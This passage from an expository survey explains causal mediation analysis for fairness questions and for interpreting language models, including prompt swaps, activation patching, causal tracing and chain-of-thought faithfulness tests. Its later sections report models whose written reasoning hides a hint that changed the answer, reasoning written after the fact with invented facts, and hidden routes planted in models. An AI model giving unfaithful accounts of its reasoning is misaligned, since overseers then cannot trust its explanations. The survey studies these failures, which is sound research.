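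Mossé and colleagues' own solution uses two graphs. Suppose a bird has learned to peck at anything red. We can say that it pecked at an object because the object was crimson or because it was red. We can draw one graph for shades and another for broad colours, with a rule that assigns each shade to a colour. Putting both in one graph, with an arrow from red to crimson, would be a mistake because nobody can change an object from red to blue without also changing its shade. The two graphs agree if changing crimson to cyan has the same effect on the bird as changing red to blue. Mossé and colleagues treat race as the broad colour and features such as ancestry, name and schooling as the shades. Changing someone's race then means changing enough of these features for the rule to assign a different race.

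This answers the claim that causal models cannot represent race. However, many different feature changes correspond to the same change of race, and they may have different effects. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" on a résumé may affect an employer differently from replacing Harvard with Howard, a historically Black university. If so, the effect of race has no single value until someone decides which feature changes to count.

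Courts also have to choose what to hold fixed when they imagine changing a person's sex. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), an employer had fired a gay man. The majority of the US Supreme Court held his attraction to men fixed, compared him with a woman attracted to men, whom the employer would have kept, and found sex discrimination. The dissenting judges held his sexual orientation fixed and compared him with a woman attracted to women, whom the employer would also have fired. Mossé and colleagues give another example, in which researchers send a man and a woman to job interviews, both in skirts and makeup. This holds clothing fixed, but few people would call it a fair test of how employers treat men and women.

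Mossé and colleagues conclude that the choice of comparison is partly moral, a position close to that of their opponents. Their model makes the choice explicit, so that others can dispute it, but does not determine which comparison to use.

### Swapping names and genders in a prompt

In the best-known experiment of this kind, researchers sent employers résumés with randomly assigned names. As Mossé and colleagues report, résumés with white-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than those with Black-sounding names. Researchers now test language models in the same way, by changing a name or a pronoun in a prompt and comparing the answers.

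A swap like this measures a controlled direct effect, with the rest of the prompt held fixed as the mediator. The degree and work history stay the same when the name changes, so the test cannot detect discrimination that operates through them. The measured effect does include any change in how the model interprets the same degree under a different name. A model that relied heavily on postcodes could show no effect in this test and still disadvantage Black applicants.

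For software, the objection about changing race is partly answered, because anyone can change a word and run the model again. But the new wording may change more than the intended concept, as with Nussbaum-Hoffer and colleagues' rewritten patient descriptions. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) changed the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9 percent of them. When they instead paraphrased one sentence and left the gender alone, it changed its answer to 14.1 percent. The two rates are statistically indistinguishable, so the first result alone is not good evidence of gender bias.

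Yang and colleagues call every such edit a compound treatment, because it changes the wording along with the attribute. They recommend comparing each swap with harmless edits to the same prompt. Their main baseline is a paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text as the swap, since larger edits tend to change more answers. They also try adding an irrelevant sentence, or running the unchanged prompt repeatedly to see how much the answers vary by chance.

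With these baselines, they repeated an earlier study that had found medical models sensitive to patients' gender and writing style. Only 5 of 120 tests were statistically significant. They also reproduced 5 significant effects from a study of racial differences in pain treatment, but harmless edits produced a matching significant effect in 4 of the 5 cases.

Gender can affect a model's decisions even when changing it alters answers no more often than paraphrasing does. Suppose that changing "he" to "she" alters 15 of 100 decisions, always from "see a doctor" to "stay at home", while paraphrasing alters 15 in no consistent direction. Only the gender change consistently makes women less likely to be told to see a doctor. Counting changed answers also misses shifts in probability that are too small to change the answer, such as a fall from 95 to 85 percent. Yang and colleagues therefore also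 compare the full probabilities and use regression to estimate the direction of an effect.

These methods detected a clear gender bias when models predicted people's occupations from short biographies, so the baseline does not account for every effect. Yang and colleagues do not address whether a model is right to respond to gender, as it may be when diagnosing a condition such as depression.

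## Parts of a neural network as mediators

Changing a word in a prompt shows how much that word affects a model's answer, but not where in the network the effect arises. To locate it, researchers choose one part of the network as the mediator M and compute how much of the effect passes through it. The direct path then includes every route that bypasses that part, and researchers don't interpret it as bias. They can rerun the network with one part overwritten, so they can compute these effects without the assumptions that studies of people require.

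Most of this research concerns transformers, the type of network behind current language models. A transformer splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and keeps a list of numbers for each token, called its hidden state. In every layer, attention heads copy information between tokens, and a feed-forward block processes each token separately. Heads and blocks add their output to the hidden state instead of replacing it, so information from earlier layers can bypass them. The mediator can be a head, a block, a whole hidden state or a single neuron, which is one number in the network.

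### "The nurse said that"

Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, introduced this approach to language models. They gave the model GPT-2 prompts such as "The nurse said that" and measured the ratio

y = P(he) / P(she)

For stereotypically male professions, they inverted the ratio. After "The nurse said that", GPT-2 gave "he" a probability of 3.1 percent and "she" 22.4 percent, so y was about 0.14. When they replaced "nurse" with "man", the probabilities were 31.5 and 2.4 percent, and y rose to about 13.1. They measured each effect as a proportional change from the starting value, so the total effect (TE) was 13.1/0.14 − 1, or about 92.6.

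Here "nurse" is the reference value x\* and "man" is x. To measure the natural direct effect (NDE) for one neuron, they ran the "man" prompt while holding the neuron at its value from the "nurse" prompt. To measure the natural indirect effect (NIE), they ran the "nurse" prompt with the neuron set to its value from the "man" prompt. The NIE measures how much changing that neuron alone shifts the choice of pronoun when the prompt still contains "nurse".

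They tested 2,873 such prompts on five sizes of GPT-2, from 82 million to 1.5 billion parameters. In GPT-2 small, the average total effect was 112.3, compared with 0.12 in an untrained network of the same size, so the association comes from training. Changing 4 percent of the neurons had as much effect as changing all of them. More than half of those neurons were in the first hidden layer or the word embeddings, the numbers that represent each word before the first layer.

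The attention-head experiments used sentences such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", changed "she" to "he", and compared the probabilities of "was caring" and "was screaming". Changing 10 of GPT-2 small's 144 heads matched the effect of changing them all, and the first six heads selected were in layers 4 and 5. The other 134 heads may still have individual effects that cancel out, since many of them reduce the overall effect.

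The effects of single parts do not always add up to their joint effect. For attention heads, the sum differed from the joint effect by at most 11.3 percent. For neurons in GPT-2 small, the sum was 4.0 and the joint effect was 112.3, so measuring neurons one at a time missed almost all of their joint effect.

### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used a similar method, causal tracing, to find where a language model recalls facts. For the prompt "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model should complete with "Seattle", it requires three runs:

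1. In the clean run, the network processes the prompt normally, and the researchers save every hidden state.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "The Space Needle", which usually makes the network lose the answer.
3. In the corrupted run with restoration, they add the same noise but overwrite one hidden state with its clean value. The later layers then compute as usual.

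The total effect is the probability of "Seattle" in the clean run minus its probability in the corrupted run. The indirect effect of the restored state is the probability of "Seattle" in the corrupted run with that state restored minus its probability in the corrupted run without the restoration.

Meng and colleagues traced 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the correct answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring a single hidden state in layer 15, at the last token of the subject's name, recovered 8.7 points. At that token, restoring feed-forward outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered only 1.6.

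Meng and colleagues also restored a state while holding the later feed-forward blocks at their corrupted values, which measures the effect along paths that avoid those blocks. States in the lowest layers then lost their effect. They concluded that feed-forward blocks in the middle layers retrieve facts about a subject when the network processes the last token of the subject's name.

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) applies the method to models that fill in masked words, and scores each state by dividing its indirect effect by the total effect. A score of 100 percent means that restoring the state fully recovered the clean prediction. The scores of different states need not add up to 100 percent, because a later state can carry the same information as an earlier one.

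### Tracing facts in text and speech

Modica, Landin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factual Recall Mechanisms Carry over from Text to Speech*, used the three runs to test whether a model recalls facts in the same way for spoken questions as for written ones. They studied SpiritLM, which its developers built by further training the text model Llama 2 on a mixture of text and speech. SpiritLM converts audio into speech tokens, so the same network processes both kinds of input.

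They used a speech synthesizer to produce spoken versions of almost 1,000 factual prompts. They kept the prompts that the model completed correctly or nearly so, and reported results on 754 of them. In each corrupted run, they added noise to the subject of the sentence. For speech, they first had to align the audio with the text to find which speech tokens belonged to the subject.

With written prompts, SpiritLM behaved almost exactly like Llama 2, with strong indirect effects around the subject and at the final token. With spoken prompts, the effects were much weaker and more spread out, although some remained around the subject. Modica and colleagues conclude that the mechanism only partly carries over from text to speech.

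They acknowledge that the difference could come from noise or from the matching of speech tokens to text tokens. Another possible reason is that a spoken word usually takes up several speech tokens, so restoring one token's state brings back less of the subject than it does in text. The indirect effect of each state could then be small even if the network processed both kinds of prompt in the same layers. The study also covers only one model and one set of synthesized recordings.

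### What each direction of patching measures

Activation patching copies saved activations from one run into another. Researchers can restore a clean state in a corrupted run, as in causal tracing, or insert a corrupted state in a clean run. The two procedures measure different effects.

| Procedure | Input to the rest of the network | Mediator | Difference measured | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
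| Restore a clean state | x\* | M_x | Y(x\*, M_x) − Y(x\*, M_x\*) | NIE |
| Insert a corrupted state | x | M_x\* | Y(x, M_x) − Y(x, M_x\*) | TIE |

*The Curse of Multiple Mediators* (Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues, 2026) proves this correspondence for transformers. Following Robins and Greenland's terminology, it calls the first effect the "pure indirect effect" and the second, the total indirect effect (TIE), the "natural indirect effect". The difference between the two is the interaction between the component and everything that bypasses it.

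Suppose two heads, A and B, are both 1 in the clean run and 0 in the corrupted run, and Y is 1 if the network gives the right answer. If the heads are redundant, either one is enough, so Y = A + B − AB. If both are needed, Y = AB.

| | Either head is enough | Both heads are needed |
|---|---|---|
| Clean run (A = 1, B = 1) | 1 | 1 |
| Clean run with A corrupted (A = 0, B = 1) | 1 | 0 |
| Corrupted run with A restored (A = 1, B = 0) | 1 | 0 |
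| Corrupted run (A = 0, B = 0) | 0 | 0 |
| NIE of A | 1 | 0 |
| TIE of A | 0 | 1 |

When two attention heads are redundant, corrupting either one in the clean run changes nothing, so testing them one at a time would suggest that neither matters, even though corrupting both makes the answer wrong. When both heads are needed, restoring either one alone in the corrupted run has no effect, but corrupting either one in the clean run does. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) uses these two cases to show that the procedures are not symmetric. Restoring a component tests whether it is sufficient to bring the behaviour back, while corrupting it tests whether it is necessary to maintain the behaviour.

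The same disagreement occurs in real networks. Given "John and Mary went to the store. John gave a bottle of milk to", GPT-2 small should answer "Mary". Vaidyanathan and colleagues measured the correct name's score minus the wrong name's, using 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. One layer-9 head, which helps copy the correct name into the answer, had the largest NIE of all 144 heads (2.575) but only the twelfth largest TIE (0.294).

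Nine other heads, which help detect which name is repeated or pass on related information, showed the opposite pattern. All nine rank among the top 26 heads by TIE, but only one does by NIE. The corrupted prompts contained three different names, so when the researchers restored these heads' signal about a repeated name, there was no repeated name for it to act on.

### Compensation between components

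A component's TIE can also be small because other components make up for its loss. According to *The Hydra Effect* (2023), removing one attention layer of a language model can cause another to compensate. Heimersheim and Nanda cite its estimate that this compensation restores about 70 percent of the lost effect, leaving about 30 percent visible. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) measures the same behaviour in Pythia-1B on a million tokens of ordinary text. The model compensates imperfectly for the loss of many heads, including heads in the last layer.

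The TIE counts this compensation as part of the component's effect, because the other components react to the change in M. A small TIE therefore correctly measures what the network would lose without the component, but is a poor measure of how much the component contributes in the intact network.

Redundant heads do not always react this way. Earlier researchers had identified several "backup" heads for the name task, four of which behave like the heads that normally copy the name. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that three of these four had about the same effect whether or not the main heads were working. But the effect of another backup head grew from 0.05 to 0.31 when the main heads were corrupted.

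Testing heads in groups can also reveal interactions that no ranking of single heads would show. Corrupting the 26 heads previously identified as responsible for the task lowered the score difference by about 4.8, but corrupting all 144 lowered it by only 3.68. The other 118 heads helped the network find the right name when the 26 were intact, but pushed it towards the wrong name when the 26 were corrupted.

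### The choice of corrupted input

Patching finds only components that respond to the difference between the two inputs. In Heimersheim and Nanda's example, the clean prompt is "The Colosseum is in". Taking activations from "The Louvre is in" locates the components that deal with the landmark, while taking them from an Italian translation of the clean prompt locates those that represent the language. Neither test would reveal a component that makes the network answer with a place name, because it does the same thing on all three prompts.

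When the corruption is random noise, its strength also affects the result. Heimersheim and Nanda report that with slightly less noise than Meng and colleagues used, a model can give the correct answer despite the corruption. Restoring a state would then have little effect.

The choice of input also affects how far the NIE and TIE disagree. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

|TIE − NIE| ≤ (change in M) × (change in the bypass) × (maximum curvature)

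The two changes are the distances between the values in the clean and corrupted runs, and the curvature measures how far the rest of the network's response is from linear. Similar prompts give small changes and therefore little interaction. When the corrupted prompt for the name task only swapped the names, ranking GPT-2 small's heads by NIE and by TIE gave nearly the same order, with a correlation of 0.92. With three different names, the correlation fell to 0.51, and in GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. Vig and colleagues changed only one pronoun, which may also explain why they found that the direct and indirect effects of heads nearly added up to the total effect.

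Similar prompts are not always better, however. When the names are swapped, both prompts contain a repeated name, so heads that detect repetition behave similarly in both runs and drop out of the top 26.

### States the network would never produce

Every patched run combines parts of two runs that never occur together. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han et al., 2025) shows that such combinations can lie outside anything the network normally produces. Suppose a layer's state consists of two numbers, and ordinary inputs give only points on or inside a circle of radius 1 centred on (0, 0). The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both possible, but taking the first number from (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which lies outside the circle.

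Grant and colleagues also found unusual states when they tested three common methods on real models. These states are harmless if the difference does not affect what the later layers compute. But they could activate a route that the network never uses on ordinary inputs, and an intervention might then produce the expected answer for the wrong reason.

To study this danger, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added hidden routes to four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The routes were inactive on every test prompt, so they did not change the models' answers, but unusual internal states could activate them. Liu and Chen then trained interventions to find a direction in the hidden state that would change the answer. When the models had to choose a pronoun, three of the four kinds of hidden route supplied most of the decision in 81 to 100 percent of the successful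 cases. These false successes could not be detected by measuring how far a state was from normal ones, because their states were often closer to normal than those of genuine successes.

The results for simple patching were more reassuring. In the unmodified models, Liu and Chen forced later neurons back into their normal range and checked how much of the decision disappeared. When they copied a whole hidden state from another prompt, no successful case depended heavily on out-of-range neurons. Cases that did depend heavily on them came mainly from trained interventions in Qwen2.5-7B, after Liu and Chen barred the training from using the most obvious directions. In one such test, 49 of 154 successes depended on neurons outside their normal range.

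This check detected 80 to 94 percent of the false successes when the planted route drove neurons out of range, but at most 2.6 percent when every neuron stayed in range and only their combination was unusual.

### Whether locating an effect shows where to edit

Meng and colleagues used their tracing results to choose where to edit a model. Their method, ROME, changes the weights of one feed-forward block so that, for example, the model places the Space Needle in Paris. The edits worked well, which seemed to confirm that tracing had found the right location. Similarly, in *What Changed?*, Jeoung and Diesner (2022) found that training GPT-2 and BERT to reduce gender bias had changed neurons most in the first two layers, and recommended that future work focus there.

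In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested the assumption on 652 individual facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit there. At layer 6, where ROME normally edits this model, the correlation was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7 percent of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8 percent.

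ROME's average score was 99 percent at layer 6 and above 96 percent at every other layer tested except the last, so within most layers there was little variation for causal tracing to predict. However, Hase and colleagues got similar results with other editing methods, models and measures of success. When they designed a version of the editing task to match causal tracing closely, tracing predicted success to some extent, but choosing an early or middle layer for every fact still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

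Restoring a state shows that it carries enough information to recover an answer, whereas an edit works only where new information can override the old. A network may have many such places.

Mediation analysis can help when choosing which large part of a system to change. In *Images Speak Louder than Words*, Weng, Gao and colleagues (2024) studied GLIP, a model that detects objects in pictures and tends to make different mistakes for pictures of men and women. On the MSCOCO picture collection, masking the people reduced this bias by 32.6 percent, while replacing gendered words with "person" reduced it by 15.5 percent. The part of the model that processes images also had larger indirect effects than the part that processes text. Weakening the gender information inside the image part reduced the bias by 22 percent, compared with 7.8 percent for the text part.

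### Natural effects at each layer in a fairness correction

*A Framework for Task-Agnostic Counterfactual Fairness in Transformers through Activation Steering* uses mediation analysis alongside a correction for racial bias in TabPFN, a 12-layer transformer that makes predictions from tables. The two tasks were predicting urinary tract infections in young children and predicting whether criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend within two years.

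The researchers made some counterfactual records by changing only the person's race, and others by having a language model also change features that it judged race to affect. To choose a layer for the correction, they switched off each layer's contribution in turn and measured how much the effect of race on the prediction fell. Switching off layer 10 reduced the effect most, but only by 1.6 percent, so the evidence that this layer is special is weak.

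They then computed the NDE and NIE at each layer with patched runs, as Vig and colleagues had done for neurons, using the original record as the reference. The correction adds a fixed vector to the activations of layer 10. This vector is based on the difference between the two records' activations, and they chose its strength based on how it changed the total effect and accuracy.

The correction reduced the total effect in seven of eight combinations of vector and dataset. In the eighth, a vector from COMPAS records in which only race had changed increased the total effect on COMPAS by 0.165. A vector from COMPAS records rewritten by the language model lowered the average change in predicted probability by 0.046 on COMPAS and 0.088 on the infection data, without a significant loss of accuracy. A vector from infection records in which only race had changed lowered it by 0.154 on the infection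 data, but accuracy fell by 5.5 percentage points.

Most of the reductions were in the NDE. The researchers take this to mean that the correction mainly removed the direct effect of race, rather than effects through correlated features. But the mediator in their calculation is a layer, so the NDE is the effect that bypasses that layer, including any such effect of correlated features. In the records where only race changed, the whole effect is direct in the sense used in discrimination cases, yet the calculation still divides it into a direct and an indirect part.

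It is also odd that a correction applied at layer 10 mostly reduced the effect that bypasses layer 10. This may be because a large shift moves the later layers into a range where they respond less to any input. Adding random vectors of the same length instead would help show whether the correction targets race or just makes the predictions less sensitive.

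## Written reasoning as the mediator of a language model's answer

Language models often write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Many people read this text as an explanation of the answer, and mediation analysis can test whether the answer depends on the text. The prompt is the cause X, the written reasoning is the mediator M, and the answer is the outcome Y. The graph also has a direct path from X to Y, because the model still reads the prompt when it answers.

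When the direct effect is large, changing the prompt changes the answer even if the reasoning stays the same, which suggests that the reasoning does not explain the answer. A large indirect effect shows that the written reasoning influences the answer, but not that it states the true reasons, because an argument written to defend a conclusion can also influence the answer. *Post hoc reasoning in chain of thought* describes such a case in Gemma-2 9B. The model's final answer could often be predicted from its internal activations before it had written any reasoning. Pushing those activations towards a wrong answer changed both the reasoning and the final answer, and the model sometimes invented facts to support the wrong answer.

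Researchers compute the effects by pasting the reasoning written for one prompt under another prompt and letting the model answer. This is activation patching with words in place of activations. The model processes the words again with the new prompt, so nothing else it had stored about the original prompt while writing carries over. The influence of that other information therefore counts as part of the direct effect.

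### Swapping problems and their reasoning

Lanham, Chen and colleagues, in *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, inserted mistakes into written reasoning, or paraphrased it, to see whether the answer changed. Paul, West and colleagues (2024) later used mediation analysis in *Making Reasoning Matter*, which they describe as the first study to do so for this purpose. They had GPT-4 alter questions such as "Is Poseidon similar to the god Vulcan?", in this case by replacing Vulcan with Neptune. The model being tested wrote reasoning for both versions.

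Let Y_01 be the answer to the original problem (0) with the reasoning for the altered one (1), and so on. Their definitions are

Direct effect = E[Y_00 − Y_10]

Indirect effect = E[Y_00 − Y_01]

If the original problem is the actual value x and the altered problem is the reference x\*, this indirect effect is the total indirect effect (TIE) and the direct effect is the total direct effect, so both include the interaction. Paul and colleagues scored the answers for correctness, so the effects below are in percentage points of accuracy.

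| Task | Model | Accuracy with its own reasoning | Indirect effect | Direct effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| StrategyQA (yes/no questions that need several facts) | ChatGPT | 69.2 | 15.3 | 9.1 |
| | GPT-4 | 93.5 | 40.0 | 22.2 |
| GSM8K (mathematical word problems) | ChatGPT | 70.1 | 56.3 | 1.0 |
| | GPT-4 | 81.1 | 21.0 | 30.0 |
| Causal understanding | ChatGPT | 58.8 | 21.1 | 27.4 |
| | GPT-4 | 72.5 | 29.1 | 48.0 |

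Paul and colleagues conclude that language models do not reliably use their reasoning when they answer. GPT-4 changed its answer only 30 percent of the time when given altered reasoning. But on the mathematical problems, they found that GPT-4 treated the altered steps as mistakes and went on to write correct ones. Correcting mistakes this way lowers the indirect effect, though most users would want a model to do so. A low indirect effect can therefore mean either that the model ignores the reasoning or that it checks the reasoning for mistakes.

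They also tested models with reasoning written by GPT-4, mainly because the smaller models could not write plausible reasoning themselves. ChatGPT was tested with both its own reasoning and GPT-4's. With GPT-4's reasoning, its indirect effect fell from 15.3 to 2.6 points on StrategyQA and from 21.1 to 4.6 on causal understanding, but hardly changed on mathematics (56.3 and 57.8). The indirect effect can therefore depend heavily on which model wrote the reasoning.

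In the same test, the base version of Llama-2-7B had an indirect effect of 27.5 points and a direct effect of 8.5 on mathematics. The chat version, which was trained on human feedback, had an indirect effect of 1.4 and a direct effect of 36.7. Paul and colleagues suggest that such training may make models less likely to rely on their reasoning. They acknowledge that their measure does not evaluate the model's internal reasoning.

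### Hints that the reasoning never mentions

In the best-known test of written reasoning, researchers put a hint in the prompt and, if it changes the model's answer, check whether the reasoning acknowledges it. Anthropic compares this to slipping a student the answer before an exam and seeing whether the student admits to using it. Models usually don't acknowledge the hint. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which Claude 3.7 Sonnet did so about 25 percent of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39 percent.

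Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, repeated the test on three small models (Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3-8B and Gemma-3-4B) and three sets of multiple-choice questions. Each hint pointed to a randomly chosen answer other than the model's original one. The "professor" hint was a sentence saying that a Stanford professor favoured that answer, and the "metadata" hint gave it in XML code. In the "black squares" hint, black squares marked the correct option in some worked examples and the suggested option in the question.

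For almost every combination of model, hint and question set, the reasoning did not acknowledge the hint in about 80 percent or more of the changed answers. The figure was close to 100 percent for the metadata and black squares hints, and about 73 percent for two larger models given the professor hint.

Another language model judged whether the reasoning acknowledged the hint. The judge's error rates, reported from a manual check of 100 texts, imply that 16 of them acknowledged it. By the same rates, the judge identified only five of these and wrongly counted nine others. These errors nearly cancel, so the overall rate is about right, but the labels on individual texts are unreliable.

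Zaman and Srivastava then used mediation analysis on reasoning that did not mention the hint. Their reference value is the prompt without a hint, and the outcome is the probability p of the hinted answer:

NDE = E[p(hinted prompt, original reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)]

NIE = E[p(original prompt, hinted reasoning) − p(original prompt, original reasoning)]

"Hinted reasoning" here means reasoning that the model wrote after reading the hint.

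- **Professor hint.** The natural indirect effect (NIE) was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three question sets. It was often about as large as the natural direct effect (NDE). For Gemma the direct effect was larger on two of the sets, and for Llama-3-8B the indirect effect was larger on two.
- **Metadata hint.** The direct effect was usually larger. In the larger model Qwen-3-32B the indirect effect was negative, so the reasoning it wrote after seeing the hint made the hinted answer less likely.
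- **Black squares hint.** The indirect effect was usually larger.

Zaman and Srivastava's explanation is that metadata gives the model the answer, so the reasoning contributes little, whereas black squares are subtle enough to act mainly by shaping the reasoning. Another of their tests offers some support for this. They left the hint in the prompt, replaced the reasoning with three dots and counted how often the answer changed. The percentages below are for their question sets combined.

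| Model | Professor | Metadata | Black squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 38 | 16 | 48 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 32 | 44 | 48 |
| Llama-3-8B | 45 | 51 | 50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 9 | 0.2 | 37 |
| Qwen-3-32B | 27 | 12 | 61 |

For Gemma and the two larger models, the reasoning mattered far more with black squares than with metadata. The two small Llama models show little difference, though Llama-3-8B often wrote no usable reasoning, so its black squares figure rests on only 16 texts. The indirect effect is largest for black squares even though this hint rarely changed the answer. On the largest question set, black squares changed 69 of Gemma's 2,376 answers, while metadata changed 2,282.

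### How a hint can act without a mention

In the paper's examples, the hint changes the model's written reasoning but is never mentioned in it. One question asks what kind of electrical path a computer needs. Without a hint, the model writes that the path must be complete and answers "closed". With a metadata hint towards "open", it writes that the path must be unobstructed and concludes that it must be open. In another example, the model first writes that a coin would sink or get stuck in a sea of mercury. After the professor hint, it writes that the flowing mercury would carry the coin along. Pasting either of the texts written after a hint under the original question would give the model an argument for the hinted answer.

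However, most of these examples end by stating the answer, as in "So, the answer is: A) Yes". If that sentence remains when the text is placed under the original question, the model can copy the answer, and the NIE will be large even if the argument before it has no influence. Measuring the NIE again without that sentence would separate the influence of the argument from that of the stated answer.

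The NDE and NIE also leave out the interaction, so they do not measure how much of the hint's effect would disappear if the reasoning stayed as it was without the hint. The TIE would measure this, and calculating it takes only one more number, the probability of the hinted answer in an ordinary run with the hint. Anyone who has run the hint test can add it with almost no extra work.

Zaman and Srivastava also report that hinted reasoning lowers the probability of the other options, and treat this as a second way the reasoning acts. But if the model assigned all its probability to the listed options, raising one would lower the total for the rest by the same amount. The two measures can differ only through the probability the model assigns to words outside the options.

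### Moving hinted reasoning to a prompt without the hint

Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, looked at where in the reasoning a hint takes effect. They gave a 14-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions, with and without a hint toward a wrong answer, such as "A professor thinks the answer is (B)". The model answered each question 100 times in each condition. They kept 40 questions on which the hint raised the hinted answer's frequency by more than 10 percentage points.

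For each question, they hand-picked one text that reached the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They placed its first sentence under the question, with the hint removed, and let the model finish the reasoning and answer 100 times. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on to the end.

The more of the written reasoning Macar and colleagues kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer. The increase was usually gradual, with no single decisive sentence. They call this "nudged reasoning". A hint slightly changes many small choices, such as which fact to recall or whether to reconsider a step, and the changes add up.

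This is the NIE of part of the reasoning, because only the reasoning text changes and the prompt still has no hint. Measuring the TIE would require the opposite swap, keeping the hint in the prompt and inserting reasoning written without it.

The choice of texts almost certainly inflates the effect. Suppose a model answers B to some question 10 percent of the time with no hint. If we cut all its texts after the fifth sentence and let it continue, it will still answer B 10 percent of the time on average, because we are only repeating the original process. But if we pick a text that ended in B, the rate will tend to climb from 10 percent towards 100 as we keep more of the text, so the curve can rise gradually even without a hint.

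The bias can produce an apparent effect when the true effect is zero. Suppose the hint does not influence the reasoning, so the true NIE is zero. Ten percent of the texts lead to B by themselves, and in another 20 percent of cases the model writes reasoning for a different answer and then switches to B because of the hint. A third of the texts that ended in B would therefore lead there without the hint, so moving only those texts to the original prompt gives B 33 percent of the time instead of 10, an apparent effect of 23 points.

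Macar and colleagues' baseline, the 100 answers to each question without a hint, does not correct for this choice. They could have controlled for it by moving every hinted text, including those that reached another answer, or by drawing the same curve for unhinted texts that happened to reach the same wrong answer, but they report neither control.

The experiment does provide other evidence that hints change the reasoning. Across all the texts, the word "Wait", which often introduces a second look at a step, appeared 30 percent less often when the prompt contained a hint. An earlier post about the experiment, *Unfaithful chain of thought as nudged reasoning*, adds that the sentences that most promoted the hinted answer tended to be those the hint had made more likely. The indirect effect is therefore unlikely to be zero, but its size remains unknown.

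In a second experiment, Macar and colleagues had Qwen3-8B decide whether to interview job applicants whose résumés were identical except for the name. They collected 500 texts for each version of eight résumés, without selecting texts by their conclusion. They then grouped similar sentences, such as those calling the applicant too senior, and used regression to estimate how much of the difference in decisions between Black women and White men went through the presence of such sentences. The average was 77.5 percent, and the mediation was statistically significant for five of the eight résumés.

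Here, though, they did not measure the mediated share by moving text between prompts. If the network leans towards a decision before it writes, as Gemma-2 often did, that leaning affects both the sentences and the decision, so the regression overestimates the sentences' effect on the decision.

### Altering a result that fixes the answer

When researchers alter free-form reasoning, it is often unclear what answer should follow. *Breaking the Chain* (Somov, Chaichuk and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using tasks in which the model first writes a structured result that determines the answer. To grade a chemistry answer, for example, the model marks each item of a rubric true or false, and the grade is the sum of the points. If the researchers flip an item, exactly one new grade follows. They then ask the model for its answer again, changing nothing else in the input.

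They tested 12 models on four tasks. The table averages their results over all 12 models, in percent, with each figure rounded separately.

| Task | Structure | Answer follows from the model's own structure | Answer follows from the altered structure | Both | Gap between own and both |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grading chemistry | True/false rubric | 63 | 58 | 46 | 18 |
| Checking claims | Answers to sub-questions | 70 | 55 | 46 | 24 |
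| Checking statements against a table | Database query | 29 | 48 | 22 | 7 |
| Predicting a program's output | Record of each step | 46 | 30 | 23 | 24 |

Somov and colleagues report gaps of around 18 to 23 points on three of the four tasks, apparently excluding the largest model. They conclude that the structures influence the answer but do not reliably control it.

Their gap cannot be negative, because it subtracts the cases that pass both tests from those that pass the first. Random errors on the second test can therefore produce a gap on their own. Comparing the two tests directly gives more mixed results. The drop is only 5 points for chemistry, 15 for claims and 16 for programs, and with tables the answer follows from the altered query more often than from the model's own query.

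The program task gives the clearest evidence of a direct path. The largest model's answers (235 billion parameters) matched its own record of the steps 74 percent of the time, but matched the altered record only 17 percent of the time. The model can work out the output directly from the program. Since the altered record is wrong about the program, ignoring it leads to the correct output, as it did when GPT-4 rejected faulty steps in mathematics. Someone who wants to steer a model by editing its intermediate results would still consider this a failure.

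Somov and colleagues also corrected structures that the models had got wrong. In most cases, the answer followed a correction less often than it followed an alteration to a correct structure. But corrections are only possible on problems where the model had already failed, so the difference may be partly because those problems are harder.

When the model passed the structure to an external tool that computed the answer, the gap usually fell below 3 points. Somov and colleagues infer that much of the original gap came from difficulty with the computation, which is plausible for adding up rubric points. But the tool also blocks the direct path, because it computes the answer from whatever structure it receives, and the model only has to copy that structure correctly. We therefore can't tell from the improvement whether the model calculates badly or relies on the original input. For the program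 task, Somov and colleagues favour the second explanation.

Telling the models that someone might have altered the structure, and that the structure took priority, had inconsistent results. For Qwen-3 8B, the strongest wording raised the share of cases that passed both tests from 52 to 63 percent for chemistry but lowered it from 31 to 21 percent for claims. Training the same model to prefer answers that follow the altered structure raised the share for chemistry to 73 percent and left that for claims almost unchanged.

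### Edited and resampled text

Each of these experiments gives a model text that it did not write for that prompt. Barez and colleagues warn that edited reasoning may be unlike anything the model would produce, so its answer could change because the text is strange rather than because the altered step mattered. Patched activations have the same problem. The opposite error is also possible, since a model may detect that a sentence does not belong and ignore it.

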